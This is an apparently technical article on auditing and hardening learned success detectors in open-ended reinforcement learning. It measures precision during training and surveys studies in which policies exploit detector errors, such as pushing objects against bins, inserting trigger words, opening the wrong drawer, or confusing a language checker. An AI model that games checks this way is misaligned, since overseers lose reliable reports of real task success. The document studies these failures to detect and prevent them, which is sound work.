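# Auditing and hardening learned success detectors during open-ended training

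## Success detectors in open-ended training and how they are fooled

Open-ended training trains an AI agent on a stream of tasks that a model (sometimes the agent itself) keeps inventing, usually inside a simulator or a video game. Researchers call the agent in training the policy, because formally it is a rule that maps observations to actions. An engineer can write checks for whether attempts succeeded by hand for a few dozen tasks, but not for an endless supply of new ones. A learned success detector replaces these handwritten checks. It is a model, or code written by a model, that takes the record of an attempt and returns a verdict on whether the policy completed the task.

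A success detector's verdict can differ from the ground truth, meaning whether the task was actually completed. This difference is a measurement error in ordinary evaluation, but it matters more in training because training pushes the policy toward whatever the detector accepts, which may include failures that look like successes.

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) took a general-purpose approach, turning success detection into a yes/no question for a model that takes both images and text, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" They fine-tuned the model on video clips that people had labelled. For one simulated household, the training set held 546,887 recorded attempts. They scored the model on unseen recordings by balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so random guessing gets 50%).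 This tested the detector only on static data, since no policy had trained against it to produce the recordings.

### The training loop

Details differ between systems, but the loop usually runs like this:

1. A task setter, normally a large language model, proposes a task in words. With no human-made answer key, this is a self-proposed task.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the system records the attempt as video, simulator state or both.
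3. The success detector returns its verdict. An attempt that it marks as successful is a claimed completion.
4. The verdict feeds back into training, either as a reward or as a filter on what the system keeps and builds on.
5. The task enters the task archive, a growing store of solved and failed tasks from which the task setter draws when it writes the next one.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) builds such a loop in a physics simulator. One language model describes a task, and another turns the description into a Python program that contains the simulated world, a reward function, a rule for ending the episode and a function named `get_success`, which returns true or false. If a further model judges the task interesting compared with those already in the archive, a small simulated robot trains on it by reinforcement learning, and then `get_success` runs. If it returns true,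 the system archives the task as solved. Otherwise, the system changes the task, for example by simplifying the world or using a different reward, and tries again. After a set number of tries, it archives the task as failed.

Faldor and colleagues first tried vision-language models as success detectors, because some tasks, such as tidying a room or building a castle, are hard to check in code. They gave the models one snapshot per second of the robot's behaviour, along with the task description and the environment code. In preliminary tests, the models were not yet accurate enough, so the team used code instead. They published no accuracy figure for that comparison, and the models they tested date from 2024.

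They also kept `get_success` separate from the reward. The reward function is complicated because it has to guide learning, while the success function only has to recognise the end result. They argue that because the success function does not affect how the agent learns, it is less open to reward hacking, where a policy collects reward without doing the intended task. The argument is reasonable within a single task but weaker across tasks, since the success verdict determines which policies later training starts from.

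One of the sample programs in the same paper shows how thin the separation can be even within a task. The task, a construction site cleanup, asks the robot to put fifteen pieces of debris into the correct bins and return to its starting point without hitting two moving vehicles. The code marks a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it touches the right bin. The bins are solid boxes, and the robot can only drive, turn and jump. Shoving every piece against the side of the right box and driving home would therefore count as a clean site. A collision with a vehicle costs a little reward but has no effect on `get_success`. Worse, the reward function itself sets the "placed" flags, and it pays its completion bonus on exactly the condition that `get_success` tests, so a policy training on this task would be optimizing the detector's criterion directly. (No agent ever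 did. The program comes from a long run in which Faldor and colleagues generated tasks without training anything, so this is a hole in a check and not an observed exploit.)

A year later, Google DeepMind did rely on a model that watches video. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent, fine-tuned from a Gemini model, that plays 3D games from the screen image with keyboard and mouse actions and can keep improving in games it has never seen. One Gemini model sets the agent's tasks, and a separate Gemini-based reward model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The written rubric for the score covers both completion and directedness (whether the agent avoided unnecessary actions). A score of 50 or more counts as success, and the agent trains on the scored attempts.

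The team tuned the rubric on a small set of recordings until its scores agreed with human judgements about which of two attempts did better. This is sensible, but it constrains the order of the scores much more than what a score of 50 means. A scorer can rank two failed attempts correctly and still put both above the success threshold.

The self-improvement that the SIMA Team reported in ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had not trained on, is hard to interpret because the reward model that supplied the training signal also produced the scores. On a fixed set of tasks, the initial agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter. Later versions did so on all of them, and their average score overtook that of people with hours of experience in the game, who were scored by the same model. Scores would rise whether the agent had learned the tasks or had learned to do whatever the reward model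 overrates. The gains in Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic worlds on demand, have the same weakness. Scores rose on nearly all training tasks, often by 25 points or more, but they presumably came from the same reward model.

The better evidence is a test in which people manually instructed the agent to work its way up ASKA's technology tree. After self-improvement on tasks from the Gemini task setter, the agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. Generous scoring by Gemini can't explain that progress, so at least part of the improvement was real. But the test is weak evidence of how many individual verdicts were right. The team scored its main benchmarks without Gemini, using simulator state, checks on the text that appears on screen, or five human ratings per video. It already had on-screen checks for some ASKA tasks, so it could probably have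 used them to verify part of the fixed-set result.

### Counting the errors

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a claimed completion in which the policy did not in fact do the task. A false negative is a real completion that the detector rejects. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, of which 300 really succeed (the numbers are invented):

| | Task really done | Task not done | Total |
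|---|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | 270 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 340 |
| Detector rejects | 30 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) | 660 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of claimed completions that are real, is 270 out of 340, or 79%. Recall, the share of real completions that the detector accepts, is 270 out of 300, or 90%. The detector agrees with ground truth on 900 out of 1,000 attempts, also 90%. Even with that level of agreement, about a fifth of the attempts it accepts, and that training therefore reinforces, are failures.

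Precision also depends on how hard the tasks are. Keep the detector exactly as it is, still accepting 90% of real successes and 10% of failures, but make the tasks so hard that only 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. It now accepts 45 real completions and 95 false ones. Agreement is still 90%, while precision has dropped to 32%. An open-ended system that keeps looking for tasks at the edge of what the policy can do will often be working in this region. (Precision can also fall because the policy itself changes under training, which the next section takes up.)

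The best-known human check on OMNI-EPIC is hard to use because it measured how often people agreed with the success detector. Someone deciding whether to trust the archive needs the detector's precision, the share of its passes that are correct. In a study with 50 participants, Faldor and colleagues found that people's judgements matched the detector's 72.7% of the time, which is compatible with a wide range of precisions. In the training run they show in detail, the detector passed 16 tasks and failed 6. If people had judged those 22 outcomes and disagreed with the detector on six, agreement would be 72.7%. Precision would be about 63% (10 out of 16) if all six disagreements were among the passes, and 100% if they were all among the fails.

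Reporting the two quantities separately is not difficult. In an audit described in *Hippo* (2026), a paper on web agents, two people reviewed 200 attempts that the evaluator had accepted, looking for lucky successes. A model judge also labelled these attempts. It matched the human labels on 183 of the 194 attempts where the two people agreed and reached a conclusion, and the paper reports the precision of the judge's "lucky" flags in a separate column.

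Developers can also make a detector that outputs a score stricter by raising its threshold. Raising SIMA 2's threshold from 50 to 70, for example, would normally remove some false completions but also lose some real ones, trading recall for precision. A function like `get_success` returns only true or false, so developers can make it stricter only by rewriting it.

### Why errors are harder to catch on self-proposed tasks

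Du and colleagues could measure their detector's accuracy because people had watched the recordings and marked the moment of success, with a majority vote where raters disagreed. A task that a model has just invented has no such labels. Accuracy on older, labelled tasks is some evidence of accuracy on the new one, but the new task may require a distinction that the labelled tasks did not, such as whether an object is in a bin or leaning against it.

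A success check can also contain the same mistake as the environment it checks. In OMNI-EPIC the same model writes both, so if it misreads the task, the misreading is likely to end up in both. The cleanup program looks like an example, because the bins cannot hold anything and the check does not require them to. The vision-language detector that Faldor and colleagues tried and set aside was prompted to count a task as failed if the environment made it impossible to solve, but `get_success` has no equivalent.

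A false success verdict can also corrupt the archive of solved tasks. When OMNI-EPIC trains on a new task, it starts from a policy that already passed the most similar solved task, and the task setter uses solved tasks as stepping stones to more complex ones. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, and the robot learned to cross it by continuing from the earlier policy. There is no sign that the first completion was false. If it had been, the system would have proposed a harder task based on a skill the robot didn't have, and started training from a policy that had practised something else. One false verdict can affect every later task that builds on it in this way. A later section covers how to undo the damage.

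False negatives also affect the archive. After the robot failed to push a box onto a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks in the same run left out pushing objects. That is the intended behaviour when the failure is real, but if the check had missed a success, the run would have steered away from a skill the policy already had.

In SIMA 2, the task setter receives the reward model's evaluations and concentrates on the agent's weaker skills. A skill with inflated scores therefore gets less practice, so a false positive can hide a weakness that the training loop is meant to fix.

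### Why false positives usually cost more

False negatives and false positives both slow learning. A false negative withholds reward for a correct attempt, but the policy can still earn that reward on another attempt. A false positive rewards a failure, so reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to repeat it. This can happen without any intent by the policy, because training reinforces whichever attempts the detector accepts. An exploitable failure class is a kind of failure that the detector repeatedly accepts and the policy can learn to produce.

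In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) argued that false positives harm learning more than false negatives when robots learn to reach a goal. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to move its tip to a target position. In one version, they flipped each negative reward to positive with some probability, creating false positives. In the other, they flipped positive rewards to negative in the same way, creating false negatives. The arm still learned when the false negative rate was very high, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

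Random errors are a useful comparison because a real detector's errors are different. Let $R_+$ be the reward for reaching the goal, $R_-$ the reward otherwise, and $p$ the probability of a flip. With false positives, the expected reward is $pR_+ + (1-p)R_-$ away from the goal and still $R_+$ at the goal, so the goal's average advantage is $(1-p)(R_+ - R_-)$. With false negatives, the expected reward is $(1-p)R_+ + pR_-$ at the goal and $R_-$ everywhere else, which gives the same advantage. Neither kind of random error therefore changes which state is best on average. The false positives probably did more harm because an arm that is still learning spends most of its time away from the goal, so they added noise to nearly all of its experience, while the false negatives affected only its rare successes.

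A learned detector's errors are usually concentrated in particular states. If it reliably accepts one wrong state, the policy receives the full $R_+$ there every time, so reaching the goal earns no more reward. Training then favors the wrong state if it is easier to reach. Lin and colleagues observed something similar when they compared several reward functions built on learned image representations. Agents exploited states that earned a high reward although they had not reached the goal. On the hardest simulated task, pushing a rope into a given shape, none of these learned rewards worked with reasonable accuracy.

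Lin and colleagues' own solution gave a positive reward only when the robot's observation exactly matched the goal image, which rules out false positives but produces a very large number of false negatives. The method performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true state. It relied on goal relabelling, in which the learner treats an observation it did reach as if that had been the goal all along, so that some rewards are always positive. A task like "extinguish the campfire" has no exact match to check for, and the result does not justify using a detector that rejects almost everything. Lin and colleagues state that a false negative is tolerable as long as the agent still earns reward for some other way of reaching the goal. A policy learns nothing from a detector that rejects every real completion of a task.

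More recent evidence comes from a setting without training. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied robots in which a vision-language model plans and issues short commands to a second model that moves the arms. A success detector decides when a command is complete, so that the planner can issue the next one. The detector normally had access to simulator data, to make it as accurate as possible. With this detector, robots completed 57% of long tasks, compared with 52% when control returned to the planner every eight seconds whether or not the command was complete.

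Hu and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the detector with false positives or false negatives at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, neither type of error hurt performance, which rose slightly. At the higher rates, false negatives reduced performance moderately and false positives reduced it drastically, probably because a false report of completion makes the planner start a step before its prerequisites are met.

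Using the 10% result as a tolerance for training would be a mistake, because nothing in this experiment learned from the detector. A policy trained on it can seek out the cases the detector gets wrong, which makes a 10% error rate much more serious than it is when the errors fall at random on a fixed robot.

Hu and colleagues also qualify their finding that false negatives have a mild effect. They drew the errors independently at each moment, so a detector that missed a completed command would probably catch it at the next check. A real detector that misses a completion because of an awkward camera angle, for example, will tend to keep missing it, and the robot may then stay on the finished command for a very long time. Hu and colleagues had already found that staying on one command for too long significantly reduces performance on multi-step tasks. False negatives also persist when a self-proposed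 task's `get_success` function contains a bug. Every retry that leaves the bug in place gets the same wrong result, and the task goes into the archive as failed however well the policy performs it. False positives are still the more dangerous error in most training runs, but recall also needs monitoring, particularly after someone has tightened the detector to improve its precision.

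## Measuring precision while the policy is being optimized

A detector has no fixed precision. Precision describes one detector judging one policy's attempts on one set of tasks, so it can fall during training even if nobody touches the detector. The formula shows where the policy comes in:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times s}{\text{TPR} \times s + \text{FPR} \times (1 - s)}$$

Here $s$ is the policy's true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is recall, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of failures that the detector accepts.

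It is tempting to measure the two rates once, on labelled recordings, and assume that training changes only $s$. Precision would then improve as the policy got better, because there would be fewer failures left to accept by mistake. But the false-positive rate is itself an average over different kinds of failure:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of failures of kind $k$ that the detector accepts, and $w_k$ is the share of the policy's failures that are of that kind. The detector determines each $f_k$, but the policy determines each $w_k$. Training rewards the kinds of failure with a high $f_k$, so it tends to make them more common.

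Suppose a detector accepts 90% of successes, 5% of ordinary failures and 90% of one exploitable failure class, such as leaving an object against the side of a bin instead of inside it. These are 1,000 attempts from the start of training and 1,000 from later on (the numbers are invented):

| | Attempts at start | Accepted | Attempts later | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 200 | 180 | 400 | 360 |
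| Ordinary failures | 780 | 39 | 350 | 17.5 |
| Exploitable failures | 20 | 18 | 250 | 225 |
| Total | 1,000 | 237 | 1,000 | 602.5 |

Precision falls from 180 out of 237, or about 76%, to 360 out of 602.5, or about 60%. The detector is unchanged, but its false-positive rate has risen from 7% to 40% because the policy now fails differently. An evaluator who assumed the rate was still 7% would have predicted a precision of 89%.

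This would be hard to notice from within the training loop. True success has doubled, the pass rate (the share of attempts that the detector accepts) has risen from 24% to 60%, and rerunning the detector on the original recordings would give the original accuracy. Yet the later policy has 365.5 more claimed completions than the initial one, and only 180 of the extra ones are real, so about half of the apparent improvement is false.

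### Collecting the data and plotting it

Measuring this takes labelled attempts from several points in the run:

1. Freeze checkpoints. Save the policy at intervals, including the policy from before training, together with the exact detector that supplied the reward at that point (weights or code, prompt and threshold).
2. Collect fresh attempts from each checkpoint, sampling actions the way training does. The task archive is no substitute, since its solved tasks are there because the detector accepted them. A replay buffer is no better if it mixes attempts by many earlier policies.
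3. Run the detector on every attempt, then label the attempts independently, without showing the labeller the verdicts. Labels on accepted attempts give precision. True success and recall also require labels on some of the rejected ones. (Later sections cover where independent labels come from and how many to collect.)
4. Plot the pass rate, true success and precision against training steps, separately for each family of tasks.

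Checkpoints should be closest together early in training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and its false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50 of a 500-step run, so a first audit at step 100 would have missed the whole rise.

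They could also measure errors with less effort than most people can, because every training question was new and had a computable answer. At each training step, they scored the 256 responses against the correct answers and got a full set of error rates. This is worth copying wherever the simulator can determine the ground truth for part of the task stream.

In open-ended training, the tasks change along with the policy, so precision can drop because the policy's behaviour has changed or because the task setter is proposing harder tasks. To separate the two causes, evaluators can run every checkpoint on both a panel of tasks fixed for the whole run and a sample of the self-proposed tasks that the policy is currently training on. If precision falls on the fixed panel, the policy's behaviour has changed in a way the detector handles badly. If it falls only on the current tasks, the more likely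 causes are harder tasks or new tasks that require a distinction the detector can't make. Precision on the current tasks still matters more for deciding whether to trust the archive, because they are what the system is storing.

Pass rate times precision equals the share of all attempts that are real, accepted completions. In the example, this share rises from 18% to 36%. If the pass rate rises while this share stays flat, the entire increase comes from false positives.

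Measuring precision separately for each task family matters because pooled precision can stay high when precision in one family collapses. If one family supplies 5% of claimed completions and its precision drops from 90% to 10%, pooled precision falls by only four points, even though the policy may have stopped doing those tasks altogether.

Training steps are the obvious horizontal axis, but a step can change the policy a lot or hardly at all. An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, which measures how differently the two policies choose their actions. For a policy that outputs action probabilities, it is the average over fresh attempts of

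$$\sum_t \left[\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) - \log \pi_0(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the initial one, and $a_t$ and $o_t$ the action and observation at step $t$. The unit is the nat. KL divergence makes it easier to compare runs with different learning rates, although it is a poor way to compare different methods of optimization.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically checked rewards for language models, recommends something similar. It asks researchers to report a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with true reward alongside training reward. Measurements at two points are enough to compare published results, but someone deciding whether to stop a run needs more of them while the run is in progress.

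### Best-of-n selection and full training

Best-of-n selection applies optimization pressure to a detector with less compute than training. The policy makes $n$ attempts at the same task, and the system keeps the one the detector scores highest, without updating any weights. This seems like a convenient way to preview the effects of training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of optimizing a policy against a learned reward model. The researchers worked with language models, where the reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements, then optimized a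 policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The two methods have different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and falls with further selection. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimized further before the true score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000.

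"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the eventual fall in true quality to distribution shift. As the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on, the link between proxy score and true quality weakens. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. But the paper tested only those two sizes, and it warns that its curves might not hold for systems capable of actively manipulating the reward model. Policies in 2026 are much more capable than the GPT-3-era models in this experiment, so the shape of the curve is a better guide than its coefficients.

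Best-of-n uses at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats of KL divergence, which is only about 10 nats for 60,000 samples. Reinforcement learning needed far more for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and then peaked at a higher gold score. This suggests also plotting true success against pass rate for success detectors.

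Their reward models gave continuous scores, however. When a detector returns only true or false, best-of-n cannot rank the accepted attempts, so it picks among them at random. On any single task, the precision of the selected attempts is therefore the same as the initial policy's, however large $n$ is. If every task had the same mix of outcomes under the initial policy in the example, then with $n = 16$ the detector would accept at least one attempt on 99% of tasks. True success would rise from 20% to about 75%, and precision would stay at 76%. Full training lowered the same detector's precision to 60%.

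(Across tasks of unequal difficulty, pooled precision can still fall as $n$ grows. On a hard task, more attempts mean more chances for a false positive, so tasks that used to produce no claimed completion start producing false ones.)

Training can change the mix of real and false completions among accepted attempts because a neural network generalizes. Reinforcing one attempt also makes similar attempts more likely, and each round samples from a policy that earlier rounds have changed. If the exploitable failure is easier to learn than the real task, its share of the accepted attempts grows. A flat best-of-n curve from a yes/no detector is therefore no evidence that training is safe. Best-of-n is more informative with a scored detector, such as the reward model in SIMA 2, because it selects the highest-scoring attempts. Precision will then fall as $n$ grows if false completions outscore real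 ones. A fall is a clear warning, but a flat curve still reflects only behaviour that the initial policy already produces.

How much optimization a learned reward can support also depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain in true quality over the initial policy then satisfies

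$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what a policy can gain by moving a given distance. The second limits what anyone can gain from a given amount of data, because the comparisons contain no information about responses outside them. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further adds risk without raising the ceiling.

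The justified divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues tested this scaling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The scaling explained 97% to 99% of the variation, but the tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the initial policy, not reinforcement learning. The result also assumes independence, whereas exploitable failure classes are dangerous because thousands of different attempts can share one flaw. The result is useful for deciding when to be suspicious, but it can't replace labelled attempts.

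### Accuracy before training and precision during it

Most published accuracy figures for robot success detectors come from fixed recordings, so it matters how well those figures predict the results of training. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoboReward*. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to watch a whole episode and rate progress from 1 to 5, and kept versions from different stages of fine-tuning. They measured each version's average error on held-out recordings from three simulated manipulation tasks, then ran reinforcement learning to convergence with each one as the reward. More accurate versions tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

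The same ordering appeared on a real robot arm with two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Success rates over 20 trials were:

| Source of reward | Average error on the benchmark | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | – | 75% | 90% |

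This is good evidence for using offline accuracy to choose between detectors, but weaker evidence that the chosen detector will stay accurate while a policy is optimized against it. The simulated comparison ranged from an off-the-shelf model to a fully fine-tuned one. Over a range that wide, accuracy would predict results even if policies exploited every version to some extent. Average error also weights all mistakes equally, so a model that gives a top score to one rare kind of failure has almost the same average error as one that doesn't, until a policy makes that failure common.

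Lee and colleagues also trained a model to predict success or failure instead of progress, and policies learned much more slowly from it than from the learned progress scores. The simulator's true success signal, which is also yes/no, worked at least as well as either, so the problem was in the learned verdicts and not in the yes/no format. They conclude that useful progress predictions are easier to learn than useful success predictions. This is a reason to train a detector on graded labels even if the system later applies a threshold.

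*Robometer* (2026), which introduces a competing reward model, contains one of the few direct counts of verdicts during training. The RoboReward model made 51 positive verdicts during online reinforcement learning, of which 6 were true and 45 false, a precision of 12%. In cluttered scenes it often gave the maximum score when the robot handled an object other than the target bowl. The Robometer model made 18 positive verdicts, all of them true. The counts are small, they come from the developers of the rival model, and the two reward models may have judged different attempts, since each was training its own policy. Still, the low precision came from a model that had the lowest error of the 22 on its own benchmark. Robometer didn't perform as well in every setting either, as *CriticHack* (2026) reports that success and wrong-object failures rose together in policies trained against it.

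*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on Assemble-Nut, a simulated pick-and-place task, using only an off-the-shelf vision-language model's success predictions as the reward. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. Every predicted success was therefore false, and precision was zero throughout. The model tended to predict success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, so a policy could collect the reward without learning the rest of the task.

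With only the reward curve, this run would have looked like steady learning. False positives seem to have been the cause. When Gumbsch and colleagues used a few expert demonstrations to rewrite the model's instructions so that it would stop accepting unfinished attempts, the success rates of policies trained on its verdicts improved across the tasks they tried, by up to 40%. These policies usually still did worse than policies trained on the simulator's own reward. The remaining gap could come from false positives that the demonstrations didn't reveal, or from real successes that the model rejected under the stricter instructions. On another task, picking and placing a soda can, the rewritten instructions removed all false positives on the demonstration clips, but the model missed 31% of the successes. Measuring precision and recall on the trained policy's attempts would distinguish these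 explanations, which success curves can't do.

Few studies have measured precision repeatedly over a whole training run. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs, and they treat growth in errors during training as a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer. They describe some evidence from other kinds of reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. He and colleagues (2026) used a model's own majority vote as the reward. The accuracy of that reward fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

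### Which false positives grow

Precision doesn't always fall, because a policy doesn't find or benefit from every error. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic runs in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced errors. Gupta and Joshi summarize these runs as showing that a false positive does serious harm when the policy can learn to trigger it.

The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker was correct except that it also accepted any response containing a chosen word. With a fully correct checker, the smaller model (Qwen3-1.7B) reached 85.6% accuracy from a start of about 20%. When the word was "Certainly", it reached only 64.3%, and with "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the checker instead accepted half of all wrong answers at random, accuracy reached 82.2%.

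The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the front of an otherwise normal solution, so it kept doing arithmetic and only lost its incentive to improve. The model rewarded for "python" began writing out code with an invented output and giving that output as the answer, so each reward made it worse at the task.

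Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. It is the average amount by which responses containing the trigger do better or worse than other responses to the same question, judged by the true answer. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, all of which the initial model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the runs show the pattern. With an accurate checker, the final true reward is about 0.9.

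| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Use the phrase within correct solutions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Use the phrase within correct solutions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeat the prompt and never answer |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solve the problem without the phrase |

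The last two rows are the most useful for an auditor. The two behaviours were about equally bad for the task, and the checker accepted both every time, but the one that was roughly twice as common at the start destroyed the policy while the other died out. Each phrase had only one run, so the exact frequencies don't matter much, but the boundary between harmless and disastrous can be narrow.

An error has no effect if the policy never reaches it. Egashira and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python". With that word as the trigger, it learned much as it did from a checker without the error. The policy also has to gain from the error. When the "python" rule worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be right, because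 conditional advantage depends on the true answers and not on how often the rule fires. More likely, the trigger stopped being worthwhile once the policy could do the sums, since a correct answer earned the reward every time and the trigger only half the time.

The initial false-positive rate did not predict these results well. In another set of runs, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then restricted the rule to one side. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers and lowered the checker's initial error rate, but the trained models did worse, probably because the rule now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

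Recall can also shift with the policy. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English at first missed nearly all successes. The miss rate fell quickly as the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese. The larger model, OLMo3-7B, learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software.

All these errors were artificial, with a single known trigger and no change in the tasks. Results with naturally occurring errors are mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose unit tests accept some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests inflated training reward by about eight points, but the false positives didn't grow over 800 steps and accuracy on held-out tests was unaffected. They also describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 runs that differed only in random seed collapsed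 when trained against a yes/no judge, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. Whether a policy finds an exploit can therefore depend on the seed, so high precision throughout one run doesn't show that the same detector will be reliable in the next.

Errors that the policy never exploits still lower precision and, in open-ended training, put unsolved tasks into the archive. But exploitable errors need the closest monitoring, and overall precision can be slow to reveal them. In the 1,000-attempt example, the exploitable class grew from 2% of attempts to 25%. If labellers record how each false completion failed, evaluators can plot each class separately and notice a growing one before it dominates. Evaluators can do part of this before training starts. Egashira and colleagues estimated the frequency and conditional advantage of their phrases from 10,240 responses by the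 untrained model. They had the true answers and already knew which phrases to look for, whereas someone with a real detector has to find its weak spots first.

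## Testing a detector on the policy's own failures before training

Egashira and colleagues could predict which errors their models would exploit because they had planted those errors. *CriticHack*, which Luo, Xu and colleagues released in October 2026, makes similar predictions about errors that nobody planted, using a few hundred attempts by the policy from before training. It grew out of experiments on an easily missed failure, in which a robot learns to do the right thing to the wrong object while its success rate goes up.

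### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task, the attempt is a wrong-object failure. All remaining failures are labeled "other", and in most of them the robot accomplishes almost nothing. The labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive as input.

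The policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded on 17.2% of attempts and produced wrong-object failures on another 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts each and changed only the source of the reward. Robometer looks at eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last one. RoboReward-8B rates the attempt from 1 to 5. As a control, other copies trained on the simulator's own completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer ended up open. The researchers then ran every trained policy from the same 512 starting conditions. These are the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

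| Source of reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator completion (control) | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-object failures, while the control increased only success. After three more runs with each reward, Robometer training still produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control. The policies had also moved about equally far from the starting policy in KL divergence, so the difference has to come from the reward rather than from harder training.

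The "published recipe" is the reward Robometer uses for online training. It penalizes the policy for every step, reduces that penalty for predicted progress, and treats the task as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. On 4,464 drawer attempts from a related experiment, this success test accepted 73% of real successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. It accepted wrong-object failures at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer stopped the step penalties sooner.

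Applying those acceptance rates to the outcome rates of the policies in the table gives a precision of about 48% before training and 47% after training on Robometer, assuming the rates carry over from one experiment to the other. Anyone monitoring precision would have seen a low but stable value while wrong-object failures grew from 14% of attempts to 25%, because real successes were growing too. After training on the control, precision would have been about 60%.

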